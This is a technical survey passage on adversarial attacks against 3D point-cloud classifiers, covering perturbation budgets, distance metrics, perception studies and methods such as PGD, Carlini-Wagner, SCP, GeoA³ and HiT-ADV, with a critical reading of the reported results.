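Converting a limit into metres requires the object's real size. A car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high has a bounding box with a diagonal of √(4.5² + 1.8² + 1.5²) = 5.07 m, so when the car is scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, one unit is about 2.54 m. For a slim bottle 30 cm tall, one unit is about 15 cm.

| Limit per coordinate | Where it appears | Car | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
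| 0.05 | the comparison of pooling operations | 13 cm | 8 mm |
| 0.16 | all shifting attacks in the benchmark of Ji and colleagues | 41 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 0.20 | adversarial training in the same benchmark | 51 cm | 3 cm |

With a limit of 0.16, a point on the car can move 70 cm if it uses the full limit in all three coordinates. Ji and colleagues say that the distance limit keeps changes imperceptible, which is hard to accept when the surface may move by more than a quarter of the car's height. However, several of the attacks also penalise distance and may stay well below the limit.

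The size of a change can also be compared with the spacing of the points. The six faces of the car's box have an area of about 35 m², so 1,024 evenly spread points lie roughly 19 cm apart, or 0.07 units. A limit of 0.16 lets a point move past two of its neighbours. However far a point slides along the surface, it stays within about 13 cm of some original point, so the Hausdorff distance from the changed cloud to the original levels off near 0.05 while the L∞ distance keeps growing.

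The scaling varies between papers. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* fits each ModelNet40 object into a unit cube. If the cube has sides of length 1, one unit on the car is 4.5 m and a shift of 0.05 is 23 cm, compared with 13 cm in the unit ball. Squared values need a square root before conversion. For example, a squared Hausdorff distance of 0.01 is a distance of 0.1, or 25 cm on the car in the unit ball.

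Budgets for the number of points vary just as much:

- *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* needed to shift 36 of 1,024 points on average to fool PointNet, with a success rate of 89.38%.
- Ji and colleagues add 100 points or remove 200 when testing, and add 200 or remove 300 when training a defence.
- *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* includes in its comparison an attack that drops the 400 most critical points.

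Some attacks penalise the size of the change instead of setting a fixed limit. Wen and colleagues minimise the classification loss plus β times a measure of geometric change, and search for the best β in ten rounds for each object, so the amount of change differs between objects. Others combine a penalty with a hard limit. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) calls L∞ the most widely used limit and adds a Chamfer penalty because L∞ alone does not keep the changes imperceptible.

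### What the distances leave out

Suppose one point of 1,024 moves 0.5 units off the surface, which is 1.27 m on the car. The two-way squared Chamfer distance is about 0.00025. If instead every point moves 0.05 units off the surface, the distance is 0.005, or 20 times as much. Hausdorff distance gives the opposite ranking, with a squared value of 0.25 when one point moves and 0.0025 when they all do.

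An attack tends to make the kinds of change that its distance measure does not penalize. Wen and colleagues combined Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and a term for local curvature, then removed each in turn. All versions fooled PointNet every time when no defence was used. After a filter deleted the 1% of points that lay farthest from their neighbours, the full attack still succeeded in 83.47% of cases, and in 82.17% without the Chamfer term. Without the Hausdorff term it succeeded in only 24.51%, because most of its effect had come from a few stray points. This experiment measured how well the attacks survived a filter, which is related to how noticeable the changes are to people but does not measure it directly.

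The choice of measure can reverse which of two changes ranks as smaller. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, shifting randomly selected points gave a Chamfer distance almost five times that of the paper's attack, but a Hausdorff distance less than one-seventh as large. The random version moved 413 points slightly, while the paper's attack moved 36 points by larger distances. Neither distance is enough to determine which change is more visible.

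Distance measures also don't capture changes in density. An attacker can slide points along a surface until some patches are crowded and others nearly bare, while the distances stay modest. Wen and colleagues penalise this by counting the points in a small ball around each point. If the whole cloud has n points in a ball of radius R, they expect m̄ = nr²/R² points in a ball of radius r. The penalty for a count of m is (m − m̄)²/m̄, multiplied by a factor for uneven spacing inside the ball. With n = 1,024 and r a tenth of R, the expected count is about 10, so the first factor is about 9 for a ball with 20 points. *Topo-ADV* reports a uniformity score alongside Chamfer, Hausdorff and L2 distance for the same reason.

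Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, argue that a simple loss or metric cannot properly constrain data as structured as a point cloud. They still cap the L∞ norm, but also restrict the directions in which points may move. Other attacks add terms for curvature, neighbour distances or topology.

### Asking people

Researchers disagree about whether changes to point clouds are easy to see. Naderi and Bajić suggest that they may be less obvious than changes to images because people are less used to looking at point clouds. Wen and colleagues argue that they are more obvious because a point cloud has no texture or shading to hide them, so viewers judge it by depth and outline, and stray points spoil the outline. Lou and colleagues offer the intuition that people notice changes more readily on smooth areas than on complicated ones.

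Wen and colleagues compared their attack with the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues in a study of 128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed pictures of an original cloud and of two altered versions, one from each attack, and the participant chose the version that looked more like the original. Across 1,500 trials, participants chose the version from the newer attack 82.06% of the time. This is good evidence that the newer attack is less conspicuous than the older one. It does not show that people would fail to notice it, because no trial asked whether a cloud had been altered.

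*MeshAdv* (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to assign altered objects to their true class or the class the attacker wanted. The workers chose the true class in 99.29% of trials. However, they saw rendered solid surfaces, which have shading that point clouds lack. A viewer can also recognise a chair while seeing that something is wrong with it, so the result does not show that the changes went unnoticed.

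*Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) came closer to testing whether people notice the changes. Twenty participants saw clean and altered clouds in random order and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. The alterations came from a backdoor attack, which plants changed samples in the training data, and were not designed to fool an already trained network. The same test would suit ordinary adversarial examples, especially if repeated at several perturbation budgets. The published results concern particular attacks and do not establish whether a budget of 0.05 or 0.16 is generally visible.

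### What a report must state

Distances from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula on clouds with the same scaling and number of points. On real scans, *Topo-ADV* reports a Chamfer distance of 0.0037 for an attack on PointNet, and *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* reports 0.000112. The gap is a factor of 33, but it mixes the difference between the attacks with any difference in formula and scaling. A report can prevent this by stating:

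- the number of points per cloud, the scaling (ball or cube, and its size) and, for a physical claim, the assumed size of the object in metres
- whether a limit applies to each coordinate, each point or the whole cloud, and whether it is a hard cap or a penalty
- for Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, the direction or directions, how it combines them, whether it squares the distances, and the set of points over which it averages
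- how many points the attack shifted, added and deleted, with any threshold used in counting
- which examples enter the average distance.

The last item matters because a weak attack can look subtle. In the ModelNet40 shifting results of *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, the attack with the smallest Chamfer distance, 0.000115, succeeded only 18.99% of the time. Ideally, a paper reports success rates at several limits on the size of the change instead of one. *Topo-ADV* does this, and restarts the attack from random points to get closer to the worst case at each limit.

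Studies that report distances also need to measure how well an attack survives defences and transfers to other networks. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) found a trade-off between how visible an attack is and how well it survives defences. Ji and colleagues found that several attacks with the smallest distances transferred poorly to other networks.

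## Shifting points

An attacker who moves existing points can either fix the largest allowed change and search within that limit for the most damaging cloud, or choose a wrong label and search for the smallest change that produces it. Both methods come from image research. *APC* (2026), a paper on defence, still names projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's method as the basis of attacks that shift points.

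### Gradient steps within a fixed budget

A loss J measures how badly the network's output fits the true label, so an untargeted attack tries to raise it. The gradient of J has three numbers for each point, which give the rate at which the loss rises as the point moves along x, y or z. With a limit ε on each coordinate, projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Start from the original cloud, or from a copy with small random shifts.
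2. Compute the gradient of J at the current cloud.
3. Move every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises J.
4. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and return the best cloud found along the way.

For a targeted attack, J is the loss for the chosen label, and step 3 lowers it. The fast gradient sign method applies the same procedure in a single step of size ε from the original cloud, and the iterated version takes several smaller steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, notes that the single step was designed for speed rather than to keep the change small.

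Because step 3 uses only the sign of each number, a point whose three gradient components are all non-zero can move only along one of eight diagonals. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, tried two alternatives. One divides each point's gradient by its own length, and the other divides the gradient of the whole cloud by its total length. Here are the resulting shifts for a toy cloud of three points with ε = 0.05:

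| Gradient of the point | Sign of each coordinate | Length of each point's gradient | Length over the whole cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (0.05, 0.05, 0) | (0.03, 0.04, 0) | (0.029, 0.039, 0) |
| (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −0.05) | (0, 0, −0.05) | (0, 0, −0.010) |
| (0, 0, 0) | no movement | no movement | no movement |

Dividing the gradient by its length over the whole cloud lets points with large gradients move much farther than the rest, which can create outliers. Liu and colleagues set ε = 1 for this version, so if only one point had a nonzero gradient, it would move by the full radius of the object.

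### Minimising the distance

Carlini and Wagner's method makes the distance part of the quantity to minimise. Xiang and colleagues adapted it to point clouds as

minimise f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′), with f(x′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ),

where t is the target class and Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. If a bottle scores 9 as a bottle, 6 as a vase and 2 as a sofa, and the attacker wants "sofa", f is 7. It reaches 0 once "sofa" has the highest score, and from then on only the distance matters.

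The weight λ decides the outcome. If it is too small, the attack succeeds with an obvious change, and if it is too large, the cloud hardly moves and keeps its label. Xiang and colleagues therefore search for it separately for each object and target:

1. Choose a λ between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Minimise the expression by gradient descent on the shifts.
3. If the network now gives the target label, record the cloud and its distance, and raise λ. Otherwise lower it.
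4. After ten rounds, return the recorded cloud with the smallest distance.

If the bounds are 0 and 100, the search tries 50 first, then 25 or 75, and after ten halvings the remaining interval is about 0.1 wide.

In the original image version, the weight c multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so the search is for the smallest weight that works instead of the largest. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack on handwritten digits rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but made larger changes. The smallest c that worked gave a change within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They also needed a change of variables to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Xiang and colleagues dropped it because a point's coordinates have no fixed maximum.

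### Choosing between them, and spotting a failed attack

PGD is quick and uses the same budget for every model, so it is convenient for adversarial training and for comparing networks. Carlini and Wagner's method takes longer but finds a small change for each object. Testers can then count how many of these changes fall below any L2 budget, so one run gives success rates for a range of budgets.

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* reports that the attack of Xiang and colleagues took an average of 94 seconds on PointNet and 29 minutes on PCT, while a gradient attack by Huang and colleagues took 1 and 10 seconds. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing the weight to save time, but this skips the search that keeps the change small.

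When either attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may be broken. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, sorted the ways in which gradient attacks break down. They tested on images, audio and malware, but these four problems can arise with point clouds too:

| Sign | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Part of the model has no usable derivative | Use the identity as that part's derivative |
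| The loss is still falling when the attack stops | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Increase either |
| The last cloud gets the right label, but an earlier one did not | The software returns the last cloud | Keep the best cloud |
| The attack fails even without a limit | The search is stuck where the loss is flat | Change the loss |

For the second problem, Pintor and colleagues measure how much the best loss so far improved in the last ten steps. If that is at least 1% of the total improvement, they take it as a sign that the attack needed longer. The third problem affected the PGD code in the four Python attack libraries most used at the time, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. This is surprising because the toolbox's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack does keep the best result, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018).

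An attack with no limit on its perturbation could rearrange a chair's points into a table, so its failure is not evidence that the network is robust. The check for zero gradients needs adjusting for PointNet, because many individual points have zero gradient even though the gradient over the whole cloud is almost never zero. A tester can count how many points the attack moves.

If the steps are too large, the loss goes up and down instead of falling steadily. In DGCNN, a large step may also change many neighbour lists at once. Steps that are too small may never reach the limit, which can be checked by multiplying the step size by the number of steps. For example, 50 steps of 0.007 can cover 0.35, enough for a limit of 0.16. None of these checks proves that a network is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, because a stronger attack may still exist.

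### The first results

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet by shifting points, and all 2,250 attacks succeeded. The average L2 norm of the perturbations was 0.3032 overall, 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes and 0.4674 for the hardest.

About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved no more than 0.03. The fifth of the points that moved most therefore accounted for at least three-quarters of the squared change. On a car scaled to the unit ball, a shift of 0.03 is about 8 cm. Xiang and colleagues call the changes nearly indistinguishable, but they support this only with pictures and report no test with viewers.

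Liu and colleagues ran a broader set of attacks on both PointNet and PointNet++. They attacked only clouds that the network classified correctly, and repeated the tests on 16 classes with distinctive shapes, because some of the 40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart. The table gives untargeted success rates:

| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | Average L2 size (PointNet, 16 classes) |
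|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole-cloud length | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 1.0 |
| Ten steps, whole-cloud length | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 0.6 |
| Ten steps, large shifts cut back | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 0.4 |
| One step, length per point | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Ten steps, length per point | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 0.7 |
| Ten steps, one point at a time | 56.4% | 9.8% | 40.9% | 2.6 |

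The ten-step attack succeeded far more often than the single-step attack and moved the points less, so the single-step attack is a poor measure of robustness. PointNet++ resisted the single-step attack better than PointNet but failed more often against the ten-step one, so testing with only the single-step attack would have ranked the two networks wrongly. Success also depends on the choice of classes. The same ten-step attack fooled PointNet in 90.1% of cases with 40 classes and 74.2% with 16, partly because turning a chair into a stool is easy, though not a serious error.

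The L2 sizes also indicate how many points moved. A single step of 0.05 per point would have given an L2 size of 1.6 if all 1,024 points had moved. The reported 1.2 corresponds to about 580 points, and the rest probably had zero gradient because of max pooling.

The last attack in the table picks the most influential point at each step and changes each of its coordinates by 0.5, which moves it 0.87 units, almost the radius of the object. These shifts leave obvious outliers. To avoid outliers in the ten-step attack, Liu and colleagues limited each point's shift to the average distance between neighbouring points, which lowered the attack's success rate on PointNet from 90.1% to 77.0%.

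They also tried targeted attacks on PointNet with the 16 classes, and 79.6% succeeded with a budget five times as large. Xiang and colleagues' optimisation succeeded every time, but on different classes and without a cap on the budget, so the two figures do not show which method is stronger.

### Weighted gradients and subsets

Gradient attacks usually give every point the same step and every cloud the same budget. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, first posted in May 2025, changes both. Its WAAttack multiplies each point's step by a weight equal to the length of that point's gradient divided by the largest single gradient component in the cloud. In the toy cloud above, the weights are 5/4 = 1.25 for the first point and 1/4 = 0.25 for the second.

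WAAttack also adjusts the step size after each move, starting from 0.007 and with at most 50 steps:

- If the loss fell by more than 4% of its starting value, the step stays the same.
- If it fell by less, the step grows by a factor of 1.6.
- If it did not fall, the step shrinks by a factor of 0.8.

A steady fall of 4% per step would bring the loss to zero in 25 steps, half the number allowed.

SubAttack, an extension of WAAttack, also leaves some points unmoved. It divides the cloud at random into four groups and tries one step on each of the 15 possible combinations of groups. It then moves only the points in the combination with the best score, which improves as the loss falls and worsens as the Chamfer, Hausdorff and L2 distances grow. Using more groups makes the changes smaller, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra group. On DGCNN, going from four groups to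 eight lowered the Chamfer distance from 0.000210 to 0.000169 and raised the time per attack from 2 to 14 seconds.

The paper compares these two attacks with eight earlier ones. On PointNet and ModelNet40, all the attacks below succeeded in every case:

| Attack | L2 | Hausdorff distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.768 | 0.0375 | 93.6 s |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.359 | 0.0056 | 97.2 s |
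| Huang and colleagues | 0.561 | 0.0257 | 0.99 s |
| Lou and colleagues | 1.422 | 0.0397 | 35.4 s |
| WAAttack | 0.181 | 0.0078 | 0.26 s |
| SubAttack | 0.163 | 0.0072 | 0.98 s |

The new attacks make by far the smallest perturbations in L2 norm, although the attack of Wen and colleagues has the smallest Hausdorff distance. The results also hold on DGCNN, PCT and CurveNet, with success rates of at least 98.5%. All four victim models date from 2021 or earlier.

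The size of the gain is less certain. Xiang and colleagues reported an L2 distance of 0.3032 for targeted attacks, but the rerun gave 0.768 for untargeted ones, which should be easier. The rerun scales its clouds to a cube instead of a ball, but that would raise 0.3032 by a factor of 1.73 at most, to 0.53. Either the rerun used poor settings for the older attack or the two papers compute L2 differently. The paper's own figures also vary. For SubAttack on DGCNN with four groups, the Chamfer distance is 0.000289 in the main comparison and 0.000210 in the test of group numbers.

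The results also depend on how the weights are scaled. When the divisor was the sum of all gradient components instead of the largest one, every step became much shorter. The attack's success rate on DGCNN fell from 99.7% to 64.1%, and the Chamfer distance fell from 0.000320 to 0.000203.

### Choosing points that work together

An attack that moves only a few points is easier to imagine on a real object than one that moves them all. In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue that older few-point attacks, such as the one in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, treat each point's contribution as independent, although networks combine neighbouring points. Their method, SCP, looks for points whose shifts reinforce each other.

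It relies on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how the slope along one coordinate changes when another coordinate moves. For t points it has 3t rows and 3t columns. If it is positive definite, the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. SCP uses a loss that the attacker wants to lower, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Rank the points by the length of their gradients and keep the top 256 as candidates.
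2. Start a set, and take the candidates one at a time. Call the set's Hessian A, the candidate's own 3×3 block C, and the terms that link them B.
3. Add the candidate if the smallest eigenvalue of C − BᵀA⁻¹B is above −0.000001. When A is positive definite and this eigenvalue is above zero, the enlarged Hessian is positive definite too.
4. Shift only the chosen points, using the method of Xiang and colleagues with ten rounds of 500 steps.

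Tang and colleagues describe cooperation as a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, but their test does not measure this. Suppose two points each move along a line, by a and b, and the loss is 3 − a − b + ½a² + ½b² + c·ab. Moving either point alone by 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375, so the separate effects add up to 0.75.

| c | C − BᵀA⁻¹B = 1 − c² | Result of the test | Fall in the loss when both move by 0.5 |
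|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | accepted | 0.625 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | accepted | 0.875 |
| −2 | −3 | rejected | 1.25 |

The test accepts a pair whose members interfere with each other and rejects the pair that cooperates most. It does ensure a bowl-shaped loss, which is easy to minimise, and this may be why the attack works. The inequality that defines cooperation in the paper also has the wrong direction for a loss the attacker minimises, and the paper uses it as printed to count cooperating pairs.

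Whatever the explanation, SCP succeeded every time on four networks. Tang and colleagues compare it with the older few-point attack on ModelNet40:

| Network | Older attack: success | Older attack: points moved | SCP: success | SCP: points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.38% | 36 | 100% | 34 |
| DGCNN | 73.64% | 138 | 100% | 62 |
| Point Transformer | 54.69% | 207 | 100% | 52 |
| Mamba3D | 73.32% | 74 | 100% | 49 |

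PGD moved between 1,003 and 1,024 points on the same networks. The paper calls SCP's count two orders of magnitude smaller, but it is only 17 to 30 times smaller. SCP's advantage over the older attack is clearest on Point Transformer and DGCNN. It is slight on PointNet, which the one-point attack of 2021 had already fooled almost every time.

The comparison favours SCP because Tang and colleagues configured it for the highest possible success rate but ran the older few-point attacks with their original settings. The distances may not be comparable either. On PointNet, SCP's L2 size of 0.521 over 34 points means a typical shift of 0.09 per point, yet the paper reports a Hausdorff distance of only 0.003. The simplest explanation is that the Hausdorff distance is squared. The unsquared distance would then be 0.056, about three times the 0.0188 listed for the older attack, whose own paper reports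 unsquared distances.

An attack that shifts fewer points has to move each one farther. SCP fooled PointNet in 98.0% of cases by shifting five points and in 87.8% by shifting only two. With two points, the perturbation had an L2 size of 0.449, so each point moved about 0.32, twice the limit of 0.16 common in other papers.

Finding the set of points takes most of the effort. On PointNet, a greedy search took 11.7 seconds per cloud and an analysis of the full Hessian took 87.9 seconds, with almost identical results. A comparison with the 34 points that have the largest gradients would be more informative, because finding them requires no Hessian, but the paper's ablations do not include one.

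### Moving 3.5% of the points in one pass

*RDPA* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves 36 of 1,024 points, or 3.5%, and picks them without using the victim model's gradients. For each point, it measures how far the 30 nearest neighbours spread in each of three perpendicular directions. It favours points where the spread is large in one direction and small in another, as along a thin part or an edge. This tends to select several small patches instead of one conspicuous region or scattered single points.

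A separate network then computes the shifts. Shi and colleagues train it once against the victim, with a loss that combines misclassification, Hausdorff distance and a penalty for points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. After training, each new cloud needs one pass through the network and no search. The attack took 0.03 seconds per cloud, compared with 15.2 seconds for the older few-point attack. Shi and colleagues also claim a rate of 2,000 clouds per second, which would be consistent with 0.03 seconds for a batch of 64 clouds but not for a single cloud.

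On PointNet, the attack succeeded in 93.52% of cases on ModelNet40 and 95.15% on ScanObjectNN, compared with 89.41% and 91.83% for the older attack. Most of the improvement came from the network that computes the shifts. Removing the part of that network that reads the whole cloud lowered success on ModelNet40 to 79.92%, while choosing the points by an older saliency score lowered it only to 90.32%.

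The attack by Shi and colleagues changes the clouds more than the older attack does. Its average Hausdorff distance was 0.0953, against 0.0201, and its Chamfer distance was nearly ten times as large. The paper's table gives these distances in metres, although the clouds are scaled to a ball of radius 1. On the car from the earlier examples, 0.0953 is 24 cm. Shi and colleagues accept the larger shifts partly because their points form small structures, which are harder to remove with filters for stray points than the isolated outliers the older attack depends on.

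## Shifting points while keeping the surface intact

RDPA makes its shifts harder to filter out by moving only a few points, in small patches. Other attacks let most of the points move but restrict how they move, so that the cloud still looks like a sample of a solid surface. These attacks try to preserve different properties, such as local curvature or the smoothness of the whole deformation.

### Where stray points come from

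A shifting attack can change three coordinates per point, and nothing in the classification loss links a point to its neighbours. Wen and colleagues observed that an attack without further constraints tends to move a small share of the points a long way instead of moving them all a little. A distance penalty reduces this, but according to Lou and colleagues, a few points still move far when an object is hard to misclassify, because each point's shift remains independent of the others.

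Stray points are easy to remove. Statistical outlier removal measures the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbours and deletes the points with the largest averages. If the points on a surface lie 0.07 apart, a point 0.5 above it is at least 0.5 from all its neighbours and stands out at once. Wen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on PointNet, then deleted a growing share of each cloud this way. The table gives the success rates that remained:

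| Attack | No filter | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| Tsai and colleagues, who penalise distances between neighbours | 100% | 23.84% | 14.50% | 8.12% |
| Wen and colleagues | 100% | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% |

The attack of Xiang and colleagues depended almost entirely on about ten of the 1,024 points in each cloud, or roughly 1%.

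Wen and colleagues argue that viewers notice these points, citing perception studies showing that contours matter more than shading and a report that gallery visitors prefer gentle curves to sharp points. The second piece of evidence is weak because a preference for curves doesn't show that people notice spikes.

### Matching the curvature: GeoA³

The attack of Wen and colleagues, GeoA³, penalises any change in how sharply the surface bends. For a point p with k nearest neighbours q and a unit normal n, which is the direction perpendicular to the surface, they approximate curvature as

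κ(p) = (1/k) Σ |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩|.

On a flat patch, the direction from a point to each neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so κ is 0. If the point rises 0.05 above neighbours that are 0.07 away along the patch, κ becomes 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.07²), or 0.58. The curvature loss compares κ at each changed point with κ at the nearest original point and averages the squared difference over the cloud.

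The objective is the classification loss plus β times the sum of the Chamfer distance, the curvature loss and 0.1 times the Hausdorff distance. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the raised point adds about 0.00033 through its own curvature, 0.00025 through the Hausdorff distance and only 0.000005 through the Chamfer distance, which fits the small drop from removing the Chamfer term. Removing the curvature term reduced success after the 1% filter to 53.85%.

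GeoA³ also uses a different classification loss from that of Xiang and colleagues, which stops pushing the cloud towards the target class once that class has the highest score. GeoA³ minimises the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so it keeps pushing and the cloud ends up further inside the target class. With the older loss, the success rate after a 20% filter was 4.44% instead of 11.71%, but the surface was slightly smoother. The Adam optimiser takes 500 steps for each value of β.

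Wen and colleagues tested PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. They measured surface quality by finding the neighbourhood that departs most from its tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface there, and averaging its points' distances from that plane. GeoA³ scored 0.097, and the three earlier attacks scored 0.160 to 0.177. GeoA³ was likely to do better on this measure because flat neighbourhoods score lower and its loss penalises new bends.

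### Staying in the tangent plane

Huang and colleagues replace the penalty with a rule: a point may move only within the tangent plane at its position. Their shape-invariant attack works as follows:

1. For each point, find the direction in which its nearest neighbours spread least, and take that as the normal.
2. Rotate and shift the coordinates so that the third axis runs along the normal.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss in these coordinates and set its third component to zero.
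4. Take a step of 0.007, return to the original coordinates and cut back any coordinate that has changed by more than 0.16.
5. Estimate the planes again and repeat, for 50 steps in all.

If the gradient at a point is (3, 4, 12) and the surface normal points along z, the attack keeps only (3, 4, 0) so that the point stays on the surface. This shortens the gradient from length 13 to 5.

A tangent plane touches a curved surface at only one point. On a sphere of radius 1, sliding a point 0.05 along the plane leaves it about 0.001 above the surface. On a rounded edge of radius 0.05, the same slide lifts it by 0.02. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness at edges and corners, where their normal estimates are also least reliable, and suggest smaller steps.

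| Victim | Success | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance, attack of Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.8% | 0.000215 | 0.0204 | 0.000325 |
| DGCNN | 99.9% | 0.000633 | 0.0127 | 0.001012 |
| CurveNet | 100% | 0.000625 | 0.0199 | 0.000748 |

The attack has no Chamfer or Hausdorff term, yet it had the smallest distances of the six attacks in this comparison. Sliding leaves a point close to other original points, which keeps both distances small. The comparison omits GeoA³, although Huang and colleagues include it in their tests against defences. When *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* ran both attacks on ModelNet40, GeoA³ had the smaller Hausdorff distance on all four networks.

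### Hiding deformation in complicated regions: HiT-ADV

Lou and colleagues accept that the shape will change and try to put the change where viewers won't expect a particular shape. Their attack, HiT-ADV, scores each point by adding its importance to the classification and the standard deviation of curvature among its neighbours. It divides the cloud into regions, takes the highest-scoring point in each, and keeps the highest-scoring of these as centres of deformation.

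Each centre cᵢ has a shift δᵢ and a width σᵢ. Any point p then moves by a weighted average of the shifts,

Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖p − cᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

so nearby points move together and no single point can fly off. The optimiser adjusts shifts and widths to lower a margin loss plus three penalties. The first keeps the shifts small and the kernels wide. The second favours narrow kernels in complicated regions and wide ones in smooth regions, and the third is Chamfer distance.

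The printed formula does not confine the change to the chosen regions, because it divides the weights by their sum, which makes them add up to 1 at every point. Suppose one centre at x = 0 shifts by 0.1, another at x = 1 shifts by −0.1, and both widths are 0.3. A point at x = −1 is one unit from the nearest centre but still moves by 0.1. With a single centre, every point in the cloud would move by the same amount. Anyone relying on the claim that the change stays hidden should check whether the released code uses the same formula.

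HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN every time on both ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, a set of objects in 16 classes. Lou and colleagues introduce a measure, CSD, that compares the local spread of curvature before and after an attack. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, HiT-ADV scored 0.47 and the next best attack 0.95, where lower is better. But HiT-ADV also uses this spread of curvature to pick its centres and set its penalty on kernel widths. Without the penalty, its score rose to 0.88, close to the 0.95 of Xiang and colleagues' much older attack. The attack of Tsai and colleagues did best on the average distance between neighbouring points, which it minimises.

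### Low and high frequencies

Whether a shift looks like a bulge or like roughness depends on how it varies between neighbours. *PWAVEP* describes the usual way to measure this, which links each point to its nearest neighbours to form a graph. For a set of shifts along one axis, one number per point, the squared differences across all links divided by the sum of the squared shifts give a frequency. In a graph of three points in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends, the possible patterns are combinations of three:

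| Shifts | Squared differences | Sum of squares | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.01, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 3 |

A cloud of n points has n such patterns, and the graph Fourier transform expresses any change as a mixture of them. An attack can therefore adjust the mixture instead of the points, then convert the result back to points. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* tested GSDA, an attack of this kind, against four networks on ModelNet40 and the real scans of ScanObjectNN, and GSDA succeeded every time. In all eight comparisons, it had a smaller Chamfer distance than GeoA³ but a larger Hausdorff distance, which GeoA³ penalises directly.

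Researchers disagree about which frequencies an inconspicuous attack should use. *PWAVEP*, which proposes a defence, argues that attackers favour high ones. Its argument uses the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one point cloud into another. For a perturbation of fixed L2 norm, the paper bounds this distance by a quantity proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the lowest frequency in the perturbation. High-frequency perturbations therefore keep the distance small, because the opposite displacements of neighbouring points cancel out.

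This shows that high frequencies keep one distance small, but not that people overlook them. Wen and colleagues try to prevent this kind of roughness, in which the surface alternates up and down from point to point. Lou and colleagues hold the opposite view, that a smooth but larger change can look natural. Their tests of AOF, a 2022 attack that concentrates on low frequencies, give an idea of the trade-off. AOF fooled PointNet every time, and 86.20% of its clouds still did so after outlier removal, close to HiT-ADV's 87.86%. But its CSD score of 2.82 was the worst of the ten attacks.

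### Changing the topology: Topo-ADV

*Topo-ADV* (April 2026) targets features such as loops and enclosed hollows, which bending and stretching preserve. A point cloud has no loops of its own, so the method looks for them at every scale by growing a radius r from zero. An edge, triangle or tetrahedron is added when r reaches the radius of the smallest sphere through its corners, provided that no other point lies inside that sphere. Features appear and vanish as r grows, and the persistence diagram records the radii at which each one appears (its birth) and vanishes (its death).

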